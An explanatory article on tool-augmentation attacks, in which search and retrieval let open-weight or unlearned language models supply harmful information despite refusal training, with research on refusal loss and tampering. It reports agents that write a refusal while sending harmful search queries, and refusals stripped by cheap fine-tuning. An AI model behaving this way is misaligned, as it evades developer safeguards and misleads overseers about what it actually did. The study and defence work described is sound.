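# Tool-augmentation attacks on safeguarded AI models and the search for defences that resist tampering

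## What a tool-augmentation attack is

A tool-augmentation attack gets harmful help from a safeguarded AI language model by connecting it to a search engine, document store or similar tool. The model's developer may have trained it to decline harmful requests or kept dangerous material out of its training data. Tools weaken both safeguards. A model can explain a page it has just retrieved even if it learned nothing about the subject in training, and models with tools tend to decline less often. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and change them, and whoever runs one decides which tools it gets and whether anyone monitors its use.

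### Weights, context and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or fragment of a word at a time. The continuation depends partly on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every user. Even a small research model has billions of them. The continuation also depends on the context, which is the text available to the program at that moment: the user's question, standing instructions from whoever operates the service, the conversation so far, and any documents that someone has added.

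A fact in a model's answer can come from its weights or from text in its prompt. A model whose training data included many accounts of the French Revolution will usually give the date of the storming of the Bastille from its weights alone. A model whose training data didn't cover the subject can give the same date if the user pastes in a page of a history book that states it, because the weights then only need to supply the ability to read.

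Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to train the assistant to refuse certain requests. A person who holds the weights can use fine-tuning just as effectively to remove those refusals. This is the most common form of what researchers call tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations to undo its safeguards.

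Much therefore depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users can only send it text and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release advanced models, nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and users can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or with clever prompts.

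### How a model uses a tool

A model that only produces text cannot open a web page, so developers wrap it in a second program that runs tools for it. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The wrapper gives the model the user's question and a list of available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a structured request naming a tool and what to look up. If it makes a request, the wrapper runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces an answer, and a model run this way is called an agent.

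Chen and colleagues write the whole episode as a trajectory:

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ, y)

Here x is the user's query, each a is an action (a tool call), each o is the observation the tool returns, and y is the final answer. The model's weights shape y and every a, but they do not determine any o, which comes from a website or a database that the model's developer may never have seen. Most of the problem arises because a developer who changes the weights can change which searches the model makes and what it does with the results, but not what the results contain.

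A harmless example comes from the Harry Potter books. Chen and colleagues used a public test called MUSE, part of which measures how well a model can be made to forget material from the books. They first fine-tuned a small open-weight model on the relevant text, so that it had something to forget, and then applied unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge. One test question asks what Harry put in his mouth just before wading into the lake for the second task. Without tools, the model answered that it was a sugar quill, a sweet from elsewhere in the series. With a searchable copy of the books attached, the model looked up the scene, retrieved a short extract and correctly answered "gillyweed". The trajectory consists of the question (x), a database search (a₁), the extract (o₁) and the answer (y).

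In the extract that Chen and colleagues print, Harry puts the gillyweed in his pocket, not his mouth, so the model had to do slightly more than copy. It may have inferred the rest, or the word "gillyweed" may have revived knowledge that unlearning had suppressed but not removed. Chen and colleagues are also inconsistent about which model failed. They label it the base model where they print the case, but elsewhere they use the case to illustrate unlearning. In another of their cases, the model had certainly gone through unlearning. Asked to complete Stephen King's nickname, "King of" something, it answered "Fantasy" on its own and "Horror" once it could search. Chen and colleagues use the term "tool-mediated recovery" for cases like this, in which an unlearned model regains the removed information through its tools.

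### Four protections, and who can switch them off

Developers have three standard protections against misuse. Refusal is a trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Monitoring means checks outside the model that look for signs of misuse, often by running a smaller model over all inputs and outputs. Intervention means the provider responds to those signs by blocking the answer, closing the account or withdrawing the model.

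A fourth protection, the model's lack of hazardous knowledge, has attracted interest more recently. Developers either remove documents on a hazardous subject before training (data filtering) or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). They hope that a model without this knowledge will stay harmless however a user prompts it.

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by whether they are inside the model, in the software around it, or in the procedures for releasing it and granting access. A safeguard's location largely determines who can remove it.

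| Protection | Where it sits | Who can switch it off in a hosted model | Who can switch it off in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | In the weights | The provider. Users can try to get round it with prompts, or wear it down through a fine-tuning service if the provider offers one | Anyone with a copy, by fine-tuning or other tampering |
| Monitoring | In software around the model | The provider only | Whoever runs the copy, by leaving the software out |
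| Intervention | In the provider's control over access | The provider only | Nobody needs to: there is no account to close, and any blocking filter is optional |
| Missing knowledge | In the weights, as a gap | The provider, by attaching a search tool or database; users, by pasting in text | Anyone with a copy, by attaching a tool or by fine-tuning on the missing material |

A model's refusals can be removed even when it runs only on its provider's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, reviews earlier experiments on closed and open models. In one, researchers stripped the protections from a closed model through its provider's own fine-tuning service. In another, a different group undid the safety training of an open model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. A closed model's provider can at least notice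 the removal and stop selling the service. With open weights, the removal is cheaper and permanent. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one.

Tampering may not be necessary to make a model refuse less. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, 2026) found that just making tools available lowered refusal in all eight open-weight models they tested.

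Some developers of open-weight models publish a content filter alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute sees some use in this, since a filter guards against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and gives honest developers something to build into their products. But the filter works only if the person who downloads the model chooses to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves output filters out of its survey of safeguards for open models for this reason.

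Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate how a developer loses the ability to intervene once it publishes a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could take down its own copy, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

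Missing knowledge differs from other safeguards because there is no mechanism to disable. The weights still lack the knowledge, but a tool makes that gap matter less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can be an advantage for a hosting provider. The provider could keep sensitive material out of the weights, hold it in a separate database, and attach the database only for users it has reason to trust, such as working scientists in the field. This works only if the provider controls the tools. An open-weight developer doesn't control them, so anyone can attach their own database.

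### The two attackers

A user of a hosted service can turn on search, upload documents and, on some services, connect outside data sources, all under the provider's supervision. The query and the final answer pass through the provider's servers, as do the tool calls and their results if the provider runs the search. To get harmful help, an attacker using such a service must word a request that the model does not refuse and avoid detection by the monitors while the model works. The attacker must do this again for each further question, and risks losing the account each time.

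Chen and colleagues focus on a deployer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private or rented machine. In their threat model, the defender can train the model however it likes before release but has no control over it afterwards. The deployer writes the instructions, selects the tools and decides which sources they search. The deployer is not monitored and has no account to lose. The deployer can also tamper with the weights, but may not bother. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that people who run a model themselves can often get what they want with much less effort by manipulating its prompts or internal representations instead of retraining it. A deployer willing to do more work can both fine-tune the model and give it retrieved text. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood this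 combined attack.

Some cases fall in between, such as a company that builds a product on a hosted model through the provider's programming interface and attaches its own search tools. The company picks the tools, as a deployer does, but its queries still go through the provider, who can monitor them and cut the company off. Defence depends on whether anyone other than the attacker can intervene between the query and the answer, so for that purpose the company belongs with the hosted user.

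A deployer can carry out a tool-augmentation attack without meaning any harm. Chen and colleagues describe a model whose maker suppresses its memory of certain copyrighted books before releasing it. A developer then builds the model into a research or writing assistant and adds web search to improve its coverage and accuracy. When a user asks about one of the books, the assistant looks it up and includes the suppressed passage in its answer. In their view, citing the source does not help if the obligation was to keep the passage out of the answer. With a hazardous subject, the sequence of events would be the same but the consequences would be worse.

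### How it differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection is another attack that involves tools, and it is easily confused with a tool-augmentation attack. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document for someone else's agent to read. For example, a recipe page might contain invisible text telling any AI system to recommend a particular brand of saucepan. The victim is the person who asked for the recipe, and perhaps also the company that runs the agent.

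In a tool-augmentation attack, the person who asks the question or who set up the agent wants the harmful answer, so no third party is needed. The pages the agent retrieves may be honest documents written for legitimate readers. In the notation above, the bad intent lies in the query, x, or in the choice of tools, whereas prompt injection corrupts an observation, o. The observations in a tool-augmentation attack must be sound for the attacker to learn anything from them.

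The defences differ for the same reason. A developer can train a model to treat retrieved text as information and never as instructions. This is sensible protection against the saucepan advertisement, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who wants the information itself.

### From "retrieval-augmentation attacks" to an open problem

The observation behind these attacks, that a language model does not need to know harmful information to provide it, is older than their name. O'Brien and colleagues credit it to Shumailov and colleagues (2024). They also cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that models often stop behaving safely once they have retrieval tools.

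In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues described models they had trained from scratch on data with the documents on a hazardous subject filtered out. The models were unusually hard to corrupt by fine-tuning. The researchers then tested whether the models would stay harmless if someone supplied the missing text. When given a passage containing the answer in the context, a setup known as an open-book test, the models answered well. The paper discusses this as "retrieval-augmentation attacks", and a footnote in the same passage mentions search-tool augmentation attacks, which is close to the later term "tool-augmentation attacks".

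By the end of the following month, several of the same researchers had joined a larger group to list unsolved problems. FAR.AI's website dates *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) to September 30, 2025, and the abstract there already mentions sixteen problems. Section 4.2.3 of the version published in March 2026 discusses "tool-augmentation attacks" under the question of whether developers can build models that resist retrieving harmful information. The newer term is broader, since a tool need not be a search engine, but the section's examples still involve searching the web, retrieving documents and synthesizing their contents.

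The reasoning in that section is that a model can pass on information it never learned if the information is in its context. The provider of a hosted model could still rely on refusal, monitoring and intervention, but a person who runs an open-weight model can disable all three. That would leave the model's missing knowledge as the only remaining defence, and retrieval supplies that knowledge.

Casper and colleagues draw two research problems from this. One is to find out how much a gap in a model's knowledge still matters once the model can search. Human experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices do, because they know what to look for and can tell a good source from a bad one. The same may be true of language models, in which case a model ignorant of a subject would research it poorly even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large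 models. This weakens the case for alarm, because in the experiment they rely on, the open-book test of O'Brien and colleagues, the researchers chose the right passage and gave it to the model. The two papers also share their leading authors, so the later paper does not independently confirm the finding.

Such an attack may also gain people little. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the harmful material is easy to find by searching, a person could use the search tool directly, and the model would then offer limited uplift (help beyond what the person could get without it). This argument is persuasive for a single fact on a single page, but less so for material that takes expertise to find, understand and piece together. The comparison between models with and without the relevant knowledge would have to use tasks involving that kind of material.

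The other research problem is to build a safeguard that resists both tool-augmentation attacks and tampering. Data filtering held up well against fine-tuning but not against retrieved text. Circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a targeted subject, stopped models from using passages they were given but did not withstand fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that safeguards that do both "remain unaddressed". Chen and colleagues trained models specifically to resist tool-mediated recovery, and reduced it. They tested these models against new tools and against prompts that force the model to search, but not against an attacker who fine-tunes the finished model, so their experiments don't show whether the models resist tampering.

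## Why models refuse less once they can search

Developers do most refusal training in plain conversation, where the model can only write a reply. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation often comply once they can search, even if nobody has tampered with their weights or planted anything in the pages they read.

### Refusal rates with and without search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested five small models: OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with three to seven billion weights. They ran each model alone, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, then as one that could search the open web. The agents decided whether to search and what to look for. A separate language model built for grading scored the responses, and it largely agreed with human checkers about refusals.

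One of the test sets was SafeArena, which contains 250 harmful web tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each model refused. Its last column covers "uncensored" versions of the open models, which other people had stopped from refusing by removing an internal signal associated with refusal.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompt | Uncensored, no search |
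|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% | not tested |

On average, the models refused 84% of the tasks without search, 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with the web. On XSTest, a set of 200 questions that are more plainly unsafe, the average refusal rates were 97%, 80% and 78%. But Llama's answers to 250 harmless questions scored about the same for safety with and without the web.

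A model that stops refusing may still give a vague or useless answer, so harm rose less than the refusal figures suggest. With web search, the average score on a five-point safety scale, where 5 is best, fell from 4.5 to 3.8 for SafeArena and only from 4.9 to 4.6 for XSTest.

Yu and colleagues tried to restore refusals with two standing instructions, which told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a search query and to check its answer before giving it. On SafeArena, this raised the web agents' average refusal rate from 61% to 70%, which reversed less than half of the drop caused by search. Llama and GPT-4o-mini nearly returned to their original rates, but Qwen and Mistral refused slightly less often with the instructions than without them.

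The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that agents built on safety-trained models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval". Most of the support comes from two other test sets, whose questions invite stereotyped answers. On SafeArena and XSTest, every agent in the main experiment refused more often than the uncensored version of its model. In an appendix, however, a Llama agent connected to a searchable document database refused 36% of SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for uncensored Llama. The comparison also favours the claim, because removing refusals had worked poorly on some models, and uncensored Llama still refused 79% of XSTest.

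A Llama agent limited to one query and one Wikipedia document already showed most of the decline in safety, and one that searched four times and took ten documents each time was only slightly worse. When Yu and colleagues improved the search queries so that the agent found about 50% of the right documents instead of 17%, its safety scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models held up better but still refused less once they had Wikipedia. The smallest Gemma model they tried, with one billion parameters, went from refusing 82% of SafeArena tasks to 24%, and the largest, with 27 billion, went from 91% to 70%.

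They suggest that models may refuse less because retrieved text leads them to treat their job as summarizing information instead of judging a request, or because the instruction to retrieve and answer takes priority over the instruction to be safe. The experiments could not separate these causes because, when an agent searches freely, the query, the page, the page's stance on the subject and the timing of the reading all vary together.

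### The same page delivered in different ways

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, removed most of this variation by choosing the pages in advance. They took 320 harmful requests, which they call behaviours, from the public test set HarmBench and collected 1,405 real, unaltered web pages on the same subjects. A language model rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes what the request asks for) to 5 (supplies it). Each behaviour had at most one page at each level, and every page in the main experiment was at least moderately relevant.

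As a harmless parallel, suppose a model is trained never to reveal how magicians do their tricks, and a user asks it how a coin vanishes. A stance-1 page might be an appeal from a magicians' society to keep such secrets, and a stance-5 page would explain the trick. The experiment compared four ways of asking the question on eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

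| Condition | In the magic example | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The user asks how the coin vanishes | 1.80 |
| Inline | The user pastes in the page and asks | 2.47 |
| Agent | The user asks the model to fetch the page and explain the trick from it | 2.66 |
| Deferred fetching | The user asks the model to fetch the page, then asks about the trick in the next message | 2.44 |

Nawal and colleagues count a response as harmful if it scores 3 or more. The share of harmful responses rose from 28.7% in the control condition to 47.1% in the agent condition, though elsewhere the paper gives 24.6% and 46.4%, a slightly larger rise. Copyright requests, a quarter of the total, reduce the rise in the average score. Models reproduced protected text from memory, so responses to these requests already averaged 3.14 in the control condition and rose only to 3.30 in the agent condition. The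 figures imply that the average for all other requests rose from about 1.35 to about 2.45.

Most of the rise came from the page's text. Pasting in the page added 0.67 points, and having the model fetch the same page with a tool added another 0.19. The extra 0.19 disappeared when the model fetched the page before it received the harmful request.

Nawal and colleagues call this timing effect "commitment bias". On their account, a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page for it is less likely to refuse afterwards. They tested some rival explanations on six of the models, using the pages that supplied the most help. Deferred fetching lowered the score by 0.29 in this test. To check whether the second message simply gave the model another chance to refuse, they opened with an unrelated greeting and then made the usual combined request. This lowered the score by only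 0.10. To check whether the page lost its influence as the conversation moved on, they added a harmless exchange between the fetch and the request. This lowered the score by a further 0.11, but a second exchange added almost nothing.

Even when pasted text was marked to resemble the result of a tool call, a real call produced higher scores in eight of nine models, so the look of tool output doesn't explain the effect either. These experiments are good evidence that timing matters, but they don't show why, because none of them measured anything like commitment inside the models. Granite, one of the eight models in the main experiment, showed no effect of timing, and in the Qwen family the effect shrank as the models got larger, from 0.41 points at 3 billion weights to 0.21 at 32 billion.

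Deferred fetching has little downside for an honest developer. On a small set of trivia questions, it raised average accuracy from 68.5% to 85.0%. But it is a choice about how to build the agent, so a deployer who wants harmful answers can build the agent without it.

### Relevance, commitment and stance

Nawal and colleagues summarize their results in a formula with three terms:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

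ΔH is the rise in harmfulness over the control condition. B is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request itself, and 0 otherwise. s is the page's stance, rescaled to run from 0 (opposed) to 1 (fully enabling). The coefficients measure the effects of relevance (α), commitment (β) and stance (γ).

Commitment is the difference between the agent condition and deferred fetching, 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22. Stance is the difference between the most enabling and the most opposed pages in the agent condition, 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. Relevance is the rise that remains when the page opposes the request and the model fetches it beforehand. The paper doesn't report this figure, but its other figures imply a value of about 0.23. An opposing page fetched by an agent raised the score by 2.25 − 1.80 = 0.45, and that rise should be the sum of relevance and commitment.

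For a fully enabling page fetched by an agent, the formula gives 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.66 = 1.11, and so a score of 2.91. This matches the measured score because the coefficients come from it. The pages in between give a fairer test:

| Page's stance | Score from the formula | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (discusses the subject without supplying what was asked) | 2.42 | 2.73 |
| 3 (supplies part of it) | 2.58 | 2.71 |
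| 4 (supplies most of it) | 2.75 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness rises unevenly as pages become more helpful, although the formula assumes an even rise. Nearly three-quarters of the increase comes between stance 1 and stance 2, where the page still supplies nothing that the request asked for. In the magic example, a newspaper review that describes the vanishing coin would weaken the model's refusal almost as much as a page explaining most of the method.

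The size of the relevance term is uncertain. For the four Qwen models, the differences between the paper's reported averages fall outside the confidence intervals it gives for them, and Nawal and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. Going by the midpoints of the intervals, the agent condition raised scores by about 0.64 points on average instead of 0.86, and opposed pages raised them by about 0.26 instead of 0.45. Subtracting the effect of commitment would then leave almost nothing to attribute to relevance. The intervals still show a rise in the agent condition for all eight models, but the case for relevance has to rest on other evidence, the best of which comes from swapping the pages.

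### Why warnings raised scores and unrelated pages did not

The average score was 2.25 with pages that opposed the request, such as safety warnings, fact-checks and advice for potential victims. This is 25% above the control score of 1.80. One would expect such pages to strengthen a refusal or at worst do nothing, so Nawal and colleagues call the result the Safe Source Paradox. Seven of the eight models had higher averages with these pages, although the confidence intervals rule out a zero effect for only five.

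Their explanation is that the page brings up a subject covered in the model's training. The magicians' appeal for secrecy doesn't reveal how the coin vanishes, but it mentions coins, sleeves and sleight of hand. If the model learned the trick in training, these mentions may influence it more than the appeal itself and prompt it to explain the trick.

If this is right, a page on another subject should have no such effect. Nawal and colleagues repeated the agent condition with pages unrelated to the requests, and the average score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the control. With opposed pages, the average was 0.10 below the control when the pages were unrelated, compared with 0.45 above it when they were related. Some of the unrelated pages contained harmful material, which makes the result more convincing, because harmful text on the wrong subject did not make models refuse less in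 general. The effect of timing also shrank, from 0.22 to 0.12.

A model given an unrelated page might score low because it replies that the page doesn't cover the question, rather than because it refuses. To help distinguish the two, a closer analysis of two Qwen models measured how likely each was to begin its answer with words typical of a refusal. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability was 83% with no page, 18% with a relevant page of warnings and 77% with an unrelated page. It rose back to 65% when GPT-4o rewrote the warnings to remove words specific to the harmful subject while keeping the cautionary tone. The 14-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with probabilities of 92%, 30%, 79% and 81% respectively in the same four conditions.

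Nawal and colleagues also checked whether the harmful details came from the pages. When a warning page had raised the score, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. The answers usually shared more words with what the same model wrote with its refusals disabled and no page to read. This fits the idea that the details came from the model's weights, although the comparison covered only 25 answers.

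Other parts of this evidence are weaker. The researchers selected cases in which the paradox had already occurred, which tends to exaggerate an effect. They also report finding 26 and 28 such cases among the hundred behaviours they sampled for each model, but then describe a test on 50 from the same samples. If stored knowledge drives the paradox, it should occur more often on subjects the model knows well, but in the smaller model it occurred less often on those subjects, in 16% of cases against 35%. Nawal and colleagues reply that the model already complied more often on familiar subjects without any page, so its score had less room to rise. That is plausible, but it means the comparison can't support their explanation.

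The swapped pages and altered warnings are strong evidence that relevance matters. Stored knowledge probably matters too, but the direct evidence for this comes from only two related models. If it does, a warning page could not have this effect on a model that never learned the subject, though a page that explained the subject still might.

### Other limits, and the results on hosted models

The study's most reliable comparison is between ways of delivering a page, because the page stays the same. The comparison between stances has to use different documents, one appealing for a secret to be kept and the other explaining the secret, and these may also differ in length, style and apparent authority. The 0.66 points credited to stance may therefore include the effects of some of those differences.

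The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. It agreed well with human graders on a sample of 400 responses, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with it on whether a response was harmful in 92% of about 800 cases. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of GPT-4o's grading, but a difference of a tenth of a point deserves little weight. Llama's scores deserve less weight than the other models' because 47% of its responses in the agent condition were another tool call instead of an answer.

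Experiments that fix the page in advance also do not test whether a model would have searched at all. When Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests and an optional web tool, tool use ranged from 1.4% of requests for OpenAI's o4-mini to 85.1% for the smallest Qwen. Filters and summaries around the agent narrowed the gap between the agent and control conditions but did not reliably close it.

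The effects were much smaller in most of the commercial systems tested. The table compares the average for the open models with results for six models accessed through a provider's interface. The first column of figures shows how much an opposed page raised the score, and the second shows how much higher the score was when the model fetched the page and answered in one step.

| Model | Effect of an opposed page | Effect of timing |
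|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 for pages, 3.7 for timing) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude refused nearly everything in the control condition and still refused most requests after reading an opposed page. Only the two Gemini models came close to the open models. Even these modest effects depend on excluding copyright requests, which the average for the open models appears to include. On copyright requests, an opposed page lowered the scores of Claude, DeepSeek and both Geminis by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues exclude these requests because the pages were mostly about enforcing copyright, not about the work the user wanted. This is reasonable, but weighting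 copyright requests by their number would eliminate or reverse the paradox in all four models.

So a strongly trained hosted model can read a relevant page and keep refusing, while a small open-weight model often can't.

### What training a model to search does to its refusals

The models in these experiments were general assistants that researchers had given a tool. Developers of search agents often also train the model to search well, using reinforcement learning. The model uses search to attempt many questions, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct answers. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied how this training affects refusals that a model learned earlier. They trained three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on ordinary factual questions. The reward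 depended on giving the right answer in the right format and did not take safety into account.

The training at first appeared to leave refusals intact. Refusal scores for the 7-billion-weight Qwen and for Llama changed by at most one point on a 100-point scale. Qwen often declined a harmful request and then searched for something safer. In the magic example, it would decline to explain the trick and look up why magicians guard their secrets. Llama's searches were less safe. With web access, it sent harmful queries in 57% of cases, even though its written answers were refusals.

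The inherited refusal depended on whether the model began to refuse before it searched. Yang and colleagues used a short nudge to make models search first. This made general assistants less safe, but the search-trained versions lost much more safety. Compared with the same models before search training, their refusal scores were up to 24% lower, their scores for the safety of answers up to 32% lower, and their scores for the safety of search queries up to 70% lower. The search-trained models also tended to send one harmful query after another until they found an answer, while the originals more often switched to safer queries or stopped.

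Their explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Search training encourages queries that closely repeat the question, because these are usually a good way to find the answer. Under the nudge, the search-trained models' queries stayed much closer to the wording of the harmful request. Measurements during training support this. As the models got better at factual questions, their queries under the nudge became less safe. Inside the model, the activity associated with writing a query moved steadily towards a pattern that Yang and colleagues had linked to harmful searches in the original assistant. Search training apparently strengthened a tendency the original assistant already had.

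This resembles commitment bias, because in both cases an early tool call makes a later refusal less likely. Even when the researchers supplied the opening of a refusal before having the model search, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models both sent harmful queries. This made their answers less safe, although the text still scored as a strong refusal.

Yang and colleagues prevented most of this damage during training by subtracting from the reward whenever a query moved towards the harmful pattern. Within 200 training steps, the models' searches were as safe as those of the original assistants. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, and the penalty added about 0.3% to the computation. This helps developers who want their search agents to stay safe, but it can't stop other people from training an open-weight model to search without the penalty. They may make the model less safe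 without intending any harm, because training it to search reduces safety even when the training questions are harmless.

### The decision to search, and tests on newer models

If an agent can refuse in words while still running a harmful search, counting refusals will miss some of what it does. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) therefore measured the decision to call the tool separately from the answer. They gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and recorded whether the model fetched it. Fetch rates ranged from 8% for Mistral 7B to 90% for Mistral Nemo and averaged about 62%. When the request was just to summarize the same page, every model fetched it at least 95% of the time, so the lower rates were a response to the harmful request and not to the address.

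In 34% of the tool calls made on harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Someone reading only the text would have concluded that the model had declined. The tool in these experiments could only read pages, so the call itself did no damage, but it put the page into the model's context.

After calling the search tool, the models gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the page caused, because a model is more likely to search for requests it is already inclined to fulfil, and the researchers had picked the most enabling page available for each request. A model can also give a harmful answer without searching. Mistral 7B rarely called the tool, but when it didn't, it answered harmfully from memory 64.5% of the time.

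To find out what makes a model hold back, Nawal and colleagues rewrote 147 of the requests piece by piece. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one, such as "describe", changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points. Replacing the harmful subject changed it by 8 points, and removing a detail such as a demand for precise steps changed it by 7. The models seem to react more to what the user wants done than to the topic. But the rewriting often changed the meaning of the whole request, so the 19 points may partly reflect unfamiliar or awkward wording.

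Training a model to refuse harmful requests in plain text sometimes also made it less likely to use tools for them. After brief training of this kind, three of the seven models fetched pages for harmful requests 20 to 62 percentage points less often, and still fetched them for nearly all harmless ones. The same training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results show that refusal can carry over from text to tools, but not how reliably it does.

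The three hosted models in the study were more restrained than most of the open ones, but not uniformly so.

| Model | Fetched the page for a harmful request | Answered harmfully after fetching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 37% |

Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusal can weaken even earlier, when the model has only been told which tools it has. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Tool Specifications Matter*. An agent's instructions normally list its tools in a structured format that resembles computer code. The entry for a weather tool, for example, has labelled fields for its name, its purpose and the type of each input. In their test, Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent given such a list and the usual agent instructions.

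Pan and colleagues then measured how well a signal inside the model, associated with refusal, separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Llama scored 0.93 as a chatbot and 0.74 as an agent. Rewriting the tool list as ordinary text with the same information raised the agent's score to 0.89, while keeping the format but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones raised it only to 0.78. Two other open models gave similar results, so the format apparently weakened the signal more than the tool descriptions did. Models may learn in training to treat this format as a cue to act, though the researchers did not test this.

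Pan and colleagues also tested two hosted models from 2026 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that use many kinds of tools besides search. Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 40% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini refused 39%. Both refused more often than two older, small open models, Llama 3.1-8B (5%) and Qwen3-8B (11%), but still accepted most of the tasks. Pan and colleagues did not give the hosted models the same tasks without tools, so these figures can't show how much of the compliance was due to the tools.

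A further test suggests that the format of the tool list matters less in GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini each saw the list in either the structured format or ordinary text, judged whether a request was safe, and acted only if they judged it safe. With ordinary text, Gemini's refusals of harmful tasks rose from 70.5% to 79.5%, as the explanation predicts, but GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 66% to 57%. GPT-5.4 mini nevertheless handled more tasks correctly with ordinary text when harmful and harmless tasks were counted together. Both models are smaller, cheaper members of their families. None of these studies tested a leading developer's flagship model of 2026, with or without a search tool.

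## How retrieved text supplies knowledge a model lacks

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests can help with them only if it has the harmful information they require. Data filtering and unlearning are meant to keep that information out of the weights, but neither controls what enters the model's context.

### What unlearning trains and what it leaves alone

Two common unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), show where the gap comes from. Both train on questions about the target subject, each paired with the answer the model should stop giving. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the answer less likely. NPO also makes the answer less likely, but it pushes less hard once the answer's probability is far below what it was in the original model, which makes training more stable.

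If x is the question and y the answer, both methods lower p(y | x), the probability of the answer given the question alone. A search adds retrieved text, o, so the relevant probability becomes p(y | x, o), which does not necessarily fall when p(y | x) does. Chen and colleagues note that training with the standard methods never includes tool calls or search results. When o contains the answer, the model only has to find it in the text and repeat it, a skill it needs for every other subject too.

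Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of English bell-ringing. If the unlearning succeeds, the model can't say how many changes make up the full set on seven bells. It can answer if someone pastes a page into its prompt that gives the number as 5,040. It may also be able to work out the answer from a page that says only that the ringers sound the seven bells in every possible order once, because the developer had no reason to remove the arithmetic needed to calculate 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040.

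### The argument that perfect unlearning would still fail

In the second case, the page doesn't contain the answer, and the model derives it from its other knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses this possibility to argue that even exact unlearning would not stop a model from doing what its developer wants to prevent. Exact unlearning would make the model indistinguishable from one never trained on the material, a result that NPO and similar methods only approximate.

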